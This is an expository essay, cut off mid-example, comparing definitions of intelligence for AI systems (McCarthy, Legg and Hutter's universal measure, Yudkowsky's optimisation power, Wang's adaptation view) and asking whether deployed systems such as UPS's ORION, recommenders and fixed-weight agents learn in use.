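# Definitions of intelligence for AI systems, and whether deployed systems adapt and learn

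## What a definition of intelligence is for, and the kinds of system it must sort

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that seem to require intelligence when people do them. AI researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. Some define it as success in reaching goals, and others as adaptation, efficiency in learning new skills, or a set of human-like abilities. The choice of definition rarely matters for people, since a person who is good at reaching goals has nearly always learned how. But it matters a great deal for software, because a program can be extremely good at a task and have no way of getting better at it.

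Suppose a company's program plans delivery routes better than any human dispatcher the company can find, but will plan exactly the same way in ten years unless somebody rewrites it. People who judge intelligence by results will be inclined to call the program intelligent, while those who think of intelligence as learning from experience will say it has none, however good its routes are. The two groups can disagree about this even if they have read the source code and agree about every line.

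Real programs come fairly close to this, though "beats every human" is an idealisation. The American parcel company UPS uses a program called ORION (On Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) to give each of its 55,000 US drivers the order of the day's stops. In *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) put the cost of building and deploying it at more than $295 million and the expected savings at $300–400 million a year. Although they work for UPS, they say only that ORION's adjustments to the standard routes beat the drivers' own on average. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, UPS still encouraged drivers to depart from the sequence when they saw something better.

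"Never improves" is a more accurate description of ORION. While the vans are loading, it collects the list of packages once a minute and works out each route from scratch, ignoring the route it produced a minute earlier. Holland and colleagues write that a depot should, in theory, see no further gains once the program is running, but the depots kept gaining in the second year and after. They attribute these gains to learning by the human planners. After seeing ORION's routes, the planners got better at estimating drivers' hours and dividing packages among the vans, and they redrew the standard routes from which the program starts.

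### Dictionary definitions and working definitions

A dictionary can't settle how AI researchers should define intelligence, as the computer scientist Pei Wang explains in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. A dictionary definition describes how people currently use a word, and a survey can establish whether it is right. A working definition is a researcher's proposal for how to use the word from now on, made to give the research a target. New theories often put old words to new uses, so breaking with the dictionary is not an objection to them.

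*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions. All 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and professional bodies mention learning, gaining knowledge, adapting or profiting from experience, but most of the 18 from AI researchers mention none of these. Marvin Minsky's, for example, is "the ability to solve hard problems".

The count seems to support those who insist that intelligence requires learning, but less strongly than the number suggests. Many of the dictionary entries list learning as one ability among several, and Merriam-Webster joins them with "or", so something that copes with new situations but never learns could still qualify. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and they regard learning as implicit in that definition because an agent would need to learn to succeed in so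 many.

Researchers can start from the same dictionary definition of intelligence and still disagree about which systems meet it. In *Is Adaptivity a Core Property of Intelligent Systems?*, ElSaid, Desell and Krutz applied the Merriam-Webster definition to a motion sensor that switches on the lights in a classroom. Two of them thought the sensor could count as intelligent, since it acquires information about the room and applies it. The third would not call anything wholly pre-programmed intelligent, and they left the disagreement unresolved.

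### Carnap's four tests

A working definition is a proposal, so it can be poor but nobody can show it to be false. Wang takes his tests for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who called replacing a vague concept with a more exact one "explication". Carnap's stock example was fish. As Brun (2015) retells it in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, the everyday concept suits a fishmonger, but biologists needed another, which Carnap labelled *piscis* and which covers, roughly, cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates. This excluded whales, which had counted as fish. The fishmongers' concept was not mistaken, since it served a different purpose.

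Carnap's tests for a definition are similarity to common use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity, all of which are matters of degree.

The similarity test keeps the new concept recognisably close to the old one. For Wang, a definition of intelligence must therefore fit an ordinary human being. It must also allow for intelligent animals, machines and possible extraterrestrials, so it can't depend on human biology or history. It has to exclude some systems, because most people do not think a program that sorts a list is intelligent, but it may ignore advertisers' use of "intelligent" to mean that a product is better than the previous model. Carnap allowed a definition to overturn even clear cases, as with the whales, if the other three tests gave a good enough reason.

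An exact definition should let people decide whether the word applies in any realistic case. It therefore can't rely on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless those are defined first, which is no easier. If intelligence comes in degrees, the definition should also provide a way to determine the degree. Mathematics helps only to a point. Wang notes that although the axioms of probability completely fix its mathematical meaning, people still argue about how to apply it.

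Wang departs from Carnap on fruitfulness. For Carnap, in Brun's account, a fruitful concept is one that figures in many laws or generalisations. Wang wants to build an intelligent machine, so he wants a definition that tells the builder which features of the human mind the machine needs and which can be left out. He also wants the definition to give AI a subject of its own, separate from the rest of computer science. A legislator would presumably want something else, such as a criterion that an inspector can check. Brun argues that reworking a concept for a practical purpose has the same structure as explication, but that different criteria apply to the result. A definition that is good for a laboratory can therefore be bad for a statute.

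Simplicity is the least important test. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, uses it to choose between candidates that already satisfy the other tests. Wang values simplicity because a simpler concept is easier to use.

The four tests conflict. Defining intelligence as the ability to solve problems is simple, and the problems can be counted. But Wang points out that people don't usually see intelligence in a program that solves a problem by trying every possibility, even when it solves the problem perfectly, so the definition does poorly on similarity. He describes the choice of a definition as a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights subjectively. Two careful people can therefore apply the same tests to the same candidates and choose different definitions. Wang still doesn't think all definitions are equally good, and his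 own makes adaptation the core of intelligence. Carnap's method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, also has no single "correct" definition, only better and worse ones for a given purpose.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to the whole procedure, saying that to replace a concept is "to change the subject" rather than to solve the problem people had with it. Someone who asks whether ORION is intelligent and receives a score on a newly invented scale may well agree. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when somebody states them exactly. His reply works well when the person has a further question, such as whether the program will cope with a city it has never served, because an exact substitute can answer that. It works less well for someone who simply wants to know what intelligence is. Carnap's similarity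 test is a safeguard against changing the subject entirely, but how much it protects depends on how similar the new concept is to the old one.

### Where a system's competence comes from

Any definition that mentions learning raises the factual questions of how each system acquired its abilities and whether it gains more through use. Engineers have roughly four ways to make a system competent, and they often combine them.

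Developers can write a system's rules themselves. Every decision in such a rule-based system follows from those rules, which encode what the developers knew.

They can also have the program search. People supply a set of options and a measure, and an optimiser looks for the option that scores best. On a delivery route, the options are the possible orders of the stops. Ten stops allow more than 3.6 million orders, and Google's guide to its routing software gives about 2.4 quintillion for twenty. A UPS driver has well over a hundred stops. No computer can check every order, so a route optimiser typically starts from a workable route, cuts and rejoins it in a few places, keeps the changes that improve the score, and stops at a route that is good but may not be the best. ORION combines several methods of this kind with constraints that UPS staff worked out by hand. They had to add these after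 the first version, which lacked them, produced routes that drivers could not follow in practice.

The remaining two ways involve learning from data, today mostly with neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such a network as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error whenever the output is wrong. After enough examples, the weights hold patterns that no programmer wrote down. In an image model, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to faces.

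Unlike training, use leaves a model's weights unchanged. The network uses its weights to turn each input into an output, and after a million questions the weights are the same as they were at the start. "Fixed weights" means that learning stops before release. The developer may later train a new version and replace the old one, but the product then improves through the developer's work, much as a rule-based system improves when a programmer edits a rule.

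The alternative is to keep training the system after release. User activity becomes training data within minutes or hours, and the updated weights go back into the live system.

### Six example systems

Six systems, chosen to cover these possibilities, recur throughout. For each, it helps to consider separately three things that might change in use: the situation the system responds to, the records it keeps, and the procedure (the rules, search method or weights) that turns inputs into outputs. People who say a system "changes" do not always mean the same one. For instance, ElSaid and colleagues say that an enormous pre-trained image network is not "adaptive" but that a tiny pre-trained network with memory cells is, though the weights of both are fixed.

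A plain household thermostat compares the room's temperature with the temperature set on its dial and turns the heating on or off. It responds to changes in the room, but its designer fixed the rule it follows, and that rule does not change with use.

The benefits-eligibility rule engine is a program in a government office. It checks an applicant's income, household size, residence and other details against conditions that staff have translated from the legislation, then returns a decision and sometimes an amount. The engine accumulates case files, but they do not affect how it treats the next applicant. When the legislature raises an income limit, a programmer updates that limit in the program.

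The delivery-route optimiser is a program like ORION. In its early years, the order of stops stayed the same once the driver had left the depot; Jack Levis of UPS told the mapping-software company Esri that the firm had made all its gains with "something that's static". UPS later had the program re-plan during the day as traffic and orders changed. Re-planning alters the driver's route but not the search method. The map is harder to classify because the optimiser's data improve through use, although people and separate software make the corrections. GPS devices in the vans record where drivers actually stop, UPS uses these records to correct the map, and a correction reaches the whole country within 15 seconds, as Holland and colleagues report.

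The medical image classifier is a neural network that its maker trained on labelled scans. For each new scan, it estimates the likelihood that, for example, a tumour is present. The maker fixed the weights when the regulator approved the product, so that hospitals would run the same version the regulator had examined. The classifier learned a great deal, but only before hospitals began using it on patients. If a hospital buys a scanner whose images look slightly different, the classifier may become less accurate, and it cannot correct this by itself. ElSaid and colleagues remark that a network with fixed weights differs only in scale from the if-statements in a smart thermostat.

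The recommender chooses which videos, songs or advertisements to show, and it keeps updating on clicks. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes one such loop. Software groups users' actions into sessions as they stream in and turns the sessions into training examples, a trainer adjusts the weights, and an updated model goes into service every ten minutes. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a recommender that starts from a version trained in advance and then updates at the same pace, so the model in service has usually trained on events less than an hour old. *Memory Layer* (2026) describes a system that cuts the delay to about 20 seconds for one part of its model. The advertising recommender in *TAGR* (2026) serves more than 400 million people a day on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou.

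Both the records and the procedure change in a recommender of this kind. Sona keeps a live profile of each user's activity over the last 72 hours, up to a thousand events. It separately adjusts weights that affect all users, though people still choose the training objective. Deleting one user's profile would not undo the changes that user's clicks had already made to the weights.

The last system is a language-model agent. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "agent" to mean a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and its examples include Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. The agent here has fixed weights. Its model runs inside a harness, the software that feeds it input, carries out its actions and keeps its notes. Suppose that on Monday the agent spends an hour finding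 out that a company's test suite fails unless a certain service is running, and writes this down in a file. On Tuesday the harness puts the file into the model's input, and the agent starts the service straight away. The agent's behaviour has changed because of what happened on Monday, although its weights have not. If the file is then deleted, the agent will have to spend the hour again on Wednesday.

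## Intelligence as success in reaching goals

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition does not mention learning. It also excludes physical ability. Getting a piano up a staircase takes both muscle and a plan for turning it on the landing, but only the planning counts as intelligence.

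McCarthy thought intelligence came in kinds and degrees, so he saw no use in asking whether a machine is intelligent, yes or no. He would call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performed impressively using mechanisms that researchers understand well. One of his examples of applied AI was MYCIN, a rule-based system from 1974 that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. He reports that it did better than medical students and practising doctors as long as people respected its limits. It was severely limited because its rules covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments but included no concept of a patient, a death or one event following another.

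The main argument for judging systems this way is that people usually want to know about results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adopted a definition of this type for that reason. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* argues that what matters is whether an AI could replace human workers or improve itself without human help, and that this depends on performance rather than on any particular internal feature. A definition based on a system's internal workings would also have to specify what to look for, and McCarthy admitted that nobody could yet characterise in general which computational procedures deserve to be called intelligent. Judging by results avoids this problem and lets people compare an insect, a person and a computer without assuming that they work alike.

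This definition also fits much of ordinary speech. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a journal reply to Wang's adaptation-based definition, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because people talk about animals and human experts in those terms. For example, a patient choosing between two surgeons asks about survival rates and rarely about how the surgeons became skilled.

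### When a thermostat has a goal

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), thinks McCarthy's definition is one of the best but needs an account of what it means to have a goal. *The Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2016) takes this account from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Whether a system has a goal depends partly on the "stance" an observer takes towards it. A system has a goal for a given observer if that observer can predict and control it better by thinking about its outcomes than about its mechanism.

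A homeowner does best to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the house at 20 degrees. A repairer needs to know about the sensor and the switch, and for the repairer the thermostat has no goal. Sutton treats a chess program the same way. A weak player should expect it to try to checkmate them, while the programmer may do better by remembering how few moves ahead it looks.

On this view, an engineer who fully understands a system will stop seeing a goal in it, and so presumably stop seeing intelligence, although the system behaves as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a co-founder of MIRI, accepts that the same could happen with people. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he says that a powerful enough mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model their brains like moving parts in a machine.

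Yudkowsky also argues that talk of goals is useful when an observer can't predict a system's intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. If a coin always lands heads, nobody gains anything by saying that it wants to land heads. The delivery-route optimiser meets Yudkowsky's condition even for the people who wrote its code. They can't name the order of tomorrow's stops without running it, but they can say with confidence that the route will be short. The benefits-eligibility engine doesn't meet the condition, because the best way to predict its decisions is to read its rules.

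None of this requires a system to learn, although Sutton cares about learning. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001), he complained that researchers were praising systems that worked well mainly because of their designers' insight. He wrote that "it matters how the system was made", because a system that relies on people to correct everything it knows can't grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads. His complaint was about which systems can grow, and a system that can't would still have some intelligence under his 2016 definition. He has since argued that language models have no real goals.

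### Legg and Hutter's measure

"Achieving goals" leaves open which goals, in what circumstances, and how to add them up. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, answer these questions with a formula for the intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, $\pi$, is formally a policy, a rule that turns everything the agent has observed so far into its next action. The agent and its environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replying with an action. The rewards represent goals in the formula, since an environment can reward the agent for winning a game, solving a puzzle or keeping a room warm.

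An environment $\mu$ determines the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.

$K(\mu)$, the complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. Most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

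The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit of $K(\mu)$, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but the examiner will mark that answer wrong. The weights are meant to ensure that agents preferring simple hypotheses do well on average.

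$V$ is an expected reward, so one lucky result does not make an agent intelligent. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger gives a player a $10 note each time the player says "yes", but in the thirteenth round shoots any player who says it. A player who was not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" in that round and survive, but "yes" was still the intelligent answer given what anyone could have known.

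Learning does not appear in the formula, but it often improves results. In another of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to say "one" every time, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, that policy is right only 18% of the time, while a player who keeps count will soon switch to "two" and be right 81% of the time.

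Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure because chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of the reward that followed each action, takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

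AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by giving every environment in $E$ its weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by discarding the programs that its observations contradict. AIXI then takes whichever action has the highest expected future reward across the remaining environments. Nobody can build AIXI because no computer can carry out these calculations.

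### A small worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| System | Reward in the 1-bit environment | 2-bit | 3-bit | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Learner | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.575 |
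| System with all three answers built in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The learner's total is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8, or 0.575. It beats both specialists because it scores in all three environments, even though it isn't the best in any of them. Like Deep Blue, the specialist in the most complex environment has a perfect result that carries little weight.

The system with the built-in answers easily outscores the learner because it has nothing to learn. The learner loses reward while it finds out what to do, and the formula doesn't adjust for that loss. The score also doesn't depend on whether the answers came from experience, a programmer or a lucky guess. Legg and Hutter write that they do not care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside".

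In another passage, on whether a child is as intelligent as an adult, they say that solving a hard problem immediately is "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence", and that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as possible. By that standard, the learner should rank above the system with the built-in answers, but their formula ranks it well below.

They would probably reply that three environments are too few. The real set is infinite, so no finite list of answers can cover it. An agent can do well across the set only by working out which environment it is in and responding to that. Even the system in the last row has to recognise which of the three environments it is facing. The reply is sound for agents near the top of the scale, but lower down, a large enough store of ready-made answers to simple problems can still beat a mediocre learner. A policy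 can also be a learner even if nobody changes it, because it takes the whole history as its input.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure, optimisation power, ranks every possible outcome by how much the agent prefers it. The number of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, divided by the total number, gives the chance of doing at least as well by picking at random. Optimisation power expresses this chance in bits, so one chance in two is 1 bit, one in four is 2 bits, and one in 1,024 is 10 bits. The measure does not require a theory of all possible environments.

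A delivery route with 10 stops has 3,628,800 possible orders. If exactly one is best and the optimiser finds it, the chance of doing as well at random is 1 in 3,628,800, so the optimiser scores about 21.8 bits. If it only finds one of the best hundred, it scores about 15.1 bits. If the route is equally good driven backwards, there are two best orders, and finding either scores about 20.8 bits.

The program achieves this without learning anything. It could try all 3.6 million orders today, then try another 3.6 million tomorrow and get another 21.8 bits. A dispatcher who found the same route after twenty years on the job would get the same score.

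The number of bits also depends heavily on how many options there are. Finding the best order for 20 stops scores about 61 bits. If the task is instead to write ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours match, only two strings qualify, one starting with 0 and the other with 1. A program of a few lines that alternates the digits therefore scores 9,999,999 bits, though hardly anyone would call it highly intelligent.

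Yudkowsky explains the mismatch by pointing out that people who see how to write such a program give credit once, for writing it, and none for each run. Deep Blue's programmers saw the chess computer as a one-time effort, although it had to search for good moves afresh in every game. He concludes that how impressive a feat seems to a human is more complicated than optimisation power, and that optimisation power alone is not intelligence. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

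"Cross-domain" excludes systems that succeed in only one domain. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* illustrates this with bees, which build hives but not dams, and beavers, which build dams but not hives. A human can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. The route optimiser falls short because it is fast and efficient but can only plan routes. The human in the example learns by watching. The definition would also accept a machine whose makers had built in the skills for every domain beforehand, but it is hard to think of anything that became so versatile that way.

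The definition includes "efficient" because a weak method can hit a small target if it has enough time or material. Natural selection produced the eye, but it needed hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of failures. MIRI says that if two agents are equally good at getting what they want, the one that uses far fewer resources seems more intelligent. It therefore suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used, but admits that this is still vague.

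### Computing the score

No program can work out the shortest description of an arbitrary environment, so nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score exactly. They reply that a definition and a test are different things, and compare the case to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that would allow significant compression. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians use a large set of tests. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that met it.

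Legg and Hutter suggest a practical test that generates environments from random programs, runs the agent in each and weights the results by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness set out to make the definition measurable and acknowledge that this is not straightforward.

The reply works for algorithms that researchers can run in thousands of artificial worlds, but less well for people. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they allow that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well. Wang, who asks that a definition fit an ordinary human being, could fairly object that we can't yet tell whether this one does.

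### The choice of reference machine

A more damaging problem is that complexity depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes in mathematics but not when the lengths set the weights. In the example with three environments, if the second and third each took one more bit to describe on another machine, the weights would be 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist in the simplest environment would still score 0.5, but the learner would drop from 0.575 to about 0.44. The learner would then count as less intelligent than the specialist, although neither had changed.

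Legg and Hutter knew about this effect but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as people used simple reference machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can be severe. They take any policy that a computer can carry out, however stupid, and construct a set of weights dominated by one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but the first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to zero forever.

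An AIXI that starts from these weights will follow the stupid policy. It will never get evidence that the threat is empty, because its observations while obeying are the same whether or not the threat is real. If all the other environments together have a hundredth of the special environment's weight, the expected value of disobeying is at most about 0.01, so AIXI keeps obeying as long as the expected value of obeying is higher than that. Leike and Hutter call these weights the "dogmatic prior".

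AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum if the weights in the measure differ from the weights it was built with. Any computable policy, including the rule inside a thermostat, can score close to the maximum under some choice of weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Probably nobody would choose such a reference machine in good faith, so the measure still works for everyday comparisons such as Deep Blue against the crude learner. But excluding the bad machines on principle requires a definition of a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter say that no such definition is in sight.

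Some critics reject the simplicity weighting no matter which machine is used. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, on Earth, agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth do better than AIXI, and that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car. Google's driving software would drive better than AIXI, even though AIXI would do better in environments that have nothing to do with driving. The average over all computable environments therefore matters little to someone who only needs a driver.

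### Resources

Wang objects that Legg and Hutter's best agent has unlimited computing power. In his view, a system needs intelligence because it lacks the time and knowledge to do things perfectly, so an agent that can examine every possibility doesn't need it. Many people react similarly to programs that solve a problem by trying everything. McCarthy partly shared this concern, though he kept resources out of his definition. He wrote that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding, and that when a computer needs that much computation to match people, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently.

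Legg and Hutter answer that a resource limit in the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limits, mentioning them adds nothing. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to call the highly capable machines it made possible unintelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. They consider efficiency important but treat it as a separate quantity, intelligence per unit of computation. Systems that learn quickly from few observations also score higher on their measure, since a slow learner loses reward.

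The rat is a good argument against MIRI's proposal to divide by resources, because the division would make the rat a genius. It is a weaker objection to Wang's view, which involves no such division. He claims that limits determine what kind of thing intelligence is, and a researcher who takes an unlimited agent as the ideal may study the wrong mechanisms even if every machine they build is finite.

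### Intelligence and power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to define intelligence roughly as Legg and Hutter do, until somebody asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes the point and adds that the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He says such people are competent but get their way mainly because many others accept their authority and work with them. He distinguishes this from skill at abstract reasoning, which he suspects may correlate less with extreme power than height does.

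Patel's other example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel infers that training AI to be very good at tasks such as coding will not by itself make a single system powerful. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism. A reader of Patel's essay replied that different people have to supply the physics, the social skill and the authority only because no human has all three, and that thousands of copies of one AI with the same goals could combine them.

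In 2008, a commenter raised the same objection with Yudkowsky, asking how optimisation power differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Dividing by resources is supposed to handle this. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* gives the example of someone who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. The recipient can now achieve far more goals in far more settings but is no cleverer, and the division cancels out the gift's effect. Stalin's achievements would likewise have to be divided by the resources of the Soviet state.

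Nobody knows how to do that division, because money, loyalty, secret police and time have no common unit. Yudkowsky has conceded that the formula is mostly a reminder to pay attention to resources. The formula also doesn't distinguish between resources someone started with and resources they gained through their own planning. If Stalin gained some of his power by out-planning his rivals, dividing by all of it penalises him for the ability the formula is meant to measure.

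McCarthy's wording excludes the gift of ten billion dollars more simply, because money is not computational. The rat's brain does its computing, which may be why people ignore the brain's small size but discount the money. The line is harder to draw for Stalin, because thousands of officials did much of the planning. Sutton counts a corporation as a system that achieves goals, and by that reasoning much of the intelligence belonged to the organisation.

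Legg and Hutter's measure is protected against Patel's objection because it averages the same agent's performance across many environments. Patel's examples are all of people in the one world where they already hold power. In the other environments, Stalin would have to start again without an army or a party, so his average score would depend on what he could work out for himself.

The same confusion can arise with ordinary software. ORION's large savings depend on the size of UPS's fleet. A firm with three vans could run the same search on similar routes and save very little. The best order for ten stops would still score 21.8 bits.

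## Intelligence as adaptation when knowledge and resources fall short

Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He would say that a route optimiser has no intelligence if it never gets better at planning routes, even if it produces excellent ones for years. Wang has used this definition since 1995 and has spent his career at Temple University building a reasoning program around it. His home page in 2026 lists a new book subtitled *The Logic of Adaptation*.

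### What counts as insufficient

For Wang, a system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough time and memory to run that procedure. A pocket calculator has both when it adds two numbers, but a doctor with a puzzling patient and a full waiting room is short of knowledge and time. Wang turns this lack of knowledge and resources into three requirements: the system must be finite, work in real time and be open.

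A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory over any given period, so it has to manage them. Wang admits that this looks trivial because every real machine is finite, but most machines leave the managing to people. *Intelligence under restriction*, a chapter of Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, gives the example of a full disk, where the user has to decide what to delete to make room for a new file.

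Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, even when the system is busy, and that each has a deadline or at least some urgency. A correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. Most programs are not designed with this in mind. If a program needs three seconds to solve a problem, a user who can only wait two seconds usually gets nothing, and a user who waits four seconds longer gets no better answer. A route optimiser does somewhat better because it can return a workable route even if it is stopped early. Wang says that such methods deal with one kind of shortage but assume there are no others.

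An open system accepts any information or task in a form it can read. The information may contradict the system's existing beliefs, and the task may be beyond its skills, but the system still has to respond reasonably. The benefits-eligibility engine is not open in this sense, because it can't work out what the legislature would have wanted when an applicant's circumstances fit none of its conditions.

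Wang's requirement of openness separates him from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, whose theory of "bounded rationality" describes how people decide with limited knowledge and time. Wang's systems can't turn away tasks they lack the knowledge to handle. If a system could accept only the tasks it can handle, its knowledge would be sufficient, even if limited.

Wang argues that a system can lack the knowledge and resources for a task when it arrives and still complete it. His condition applies to the system's situation as a whole, so an intelligent system can also do easy tasks. For example, people tie their shoelaces by routine and need intelligence only when a lace snaps.

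A system in this position can never be sure it has found the best answer. The future may not resemble its past, and it doesn't have time to consider every option it has identified as relevant. It can only be expected to do the best its experience and time allow, which Wang calls "relative rationality".

### Adaptation as an attempt

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean that a system draws on its past experience to predict what will happen and to decide how to allocate its limited resources. The changes must happen within a single system's lifetime and depend on its experience. Evolution doesn't qualify, because mutations arise regardless of an animal's experience and selection then keeps the useful ones.

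Thórisson (2020) points out in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* that the word "adaptation" is still rather loose, since even sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket. Thórisson considers Wang's definition the most important so far, but would add that the system or somebody else must be able to put arbitrary constraints on how it adapts. For example, a person can do the dishes before noon, without breaking any, or both, but nobody can give evolution instructions like these.

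Wang also says that adaptation is an attempt and need not succeed. Suppose a shopkeeper runs out of umbrellas in three wet Aprils, orders twice as many for the fourth, and loses money because it stays dry. Wang would still call the larger order adaptive, because he judges an adjustment by the experience that came before it. *Intelligence as adaptation*, another chapter of his online book, bases this on David Hume's argument that nothing guarantees that the future will be like the past, or even that it probably will be.

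Legg and Hutter also avoid judging an agent by luck, so their formula uses expected reward. But their agents need to do well on average, while Wang sets no minimum level of success. Under Wang's definition, a system that kept drawing reasonable but useless lessons from a chaotic environment would still count as adapting. Xu (2024), also at Temple, is stricter in *What is Meant by AGI?*, requiring a system's performance to tend to improve while its environment is relatively stable. This is easier to check from outside than whether a failing system is attempting to adapt, which requires looking at how the system works.

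### Instinctive systems

For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", however great the ability. He calls such a system instinctive. Its design entirely determines how it turns problems into solutions, and nothing that happens to it changes this.

Programmers normally define a problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, find an algorithm that carries out the mapping step by step, and implement it. They can't do this if nobody can define the problem precisely, nobody knows an algorithm, or the algorithm would take too long. People deal with such problems all the time, imperfectly but well enough to survive. Wang thinks intelligence is the ability to handle them this way, and that ordinary software works on a fundamentally different principle.

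He therefore leaves ordinary software off the scale of intelligence rather than putting it at the bottom. He argues that if every program had a little intelligence, calling a system intelligent would give researchers no more information than calling it a computer program.

Wang's position also explains the "AI effect". AI researchers have long complained that as soon as a program solves a problem, people stop regarding the solution as AI. Wang thinks people are right, because solving the problem took intelligence while nobody knew how to do it, but the researchers supplied that intelligence, and the finished program only has to compute. Thórisson and Xu explain the effect in much the same way.

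Wang's own program, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), is an example of what he wants instead. Its designers supply inference rules and routines for dividing time among tasks, but its beliefs and skills come mostly from experience, and it can revise them at any time. If a user gives NARS the same task twice, it may reason differently the second time because its memory has changed. NARS can do very little when it starts, and Wang advises against using it for any job that an existing program already does efficiently.

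### A fixed system and a learner

*Intelligence as adaptation* illustrates the difference with a graph of a system's problem-solving ability over time, in which the slope represents intelligence. An instinctive system is a horizontal line, and a system that learns at a steady rate is a rising one.

Suppose a warehouse has two packing machines. The fixed machine packs 90 orders an hour and never changes. The learning machine starts at 20 orders an hour and gains 5 orders an hour each week. In week 20, the warehouse switches to a kind of box that neither machine has handled before.

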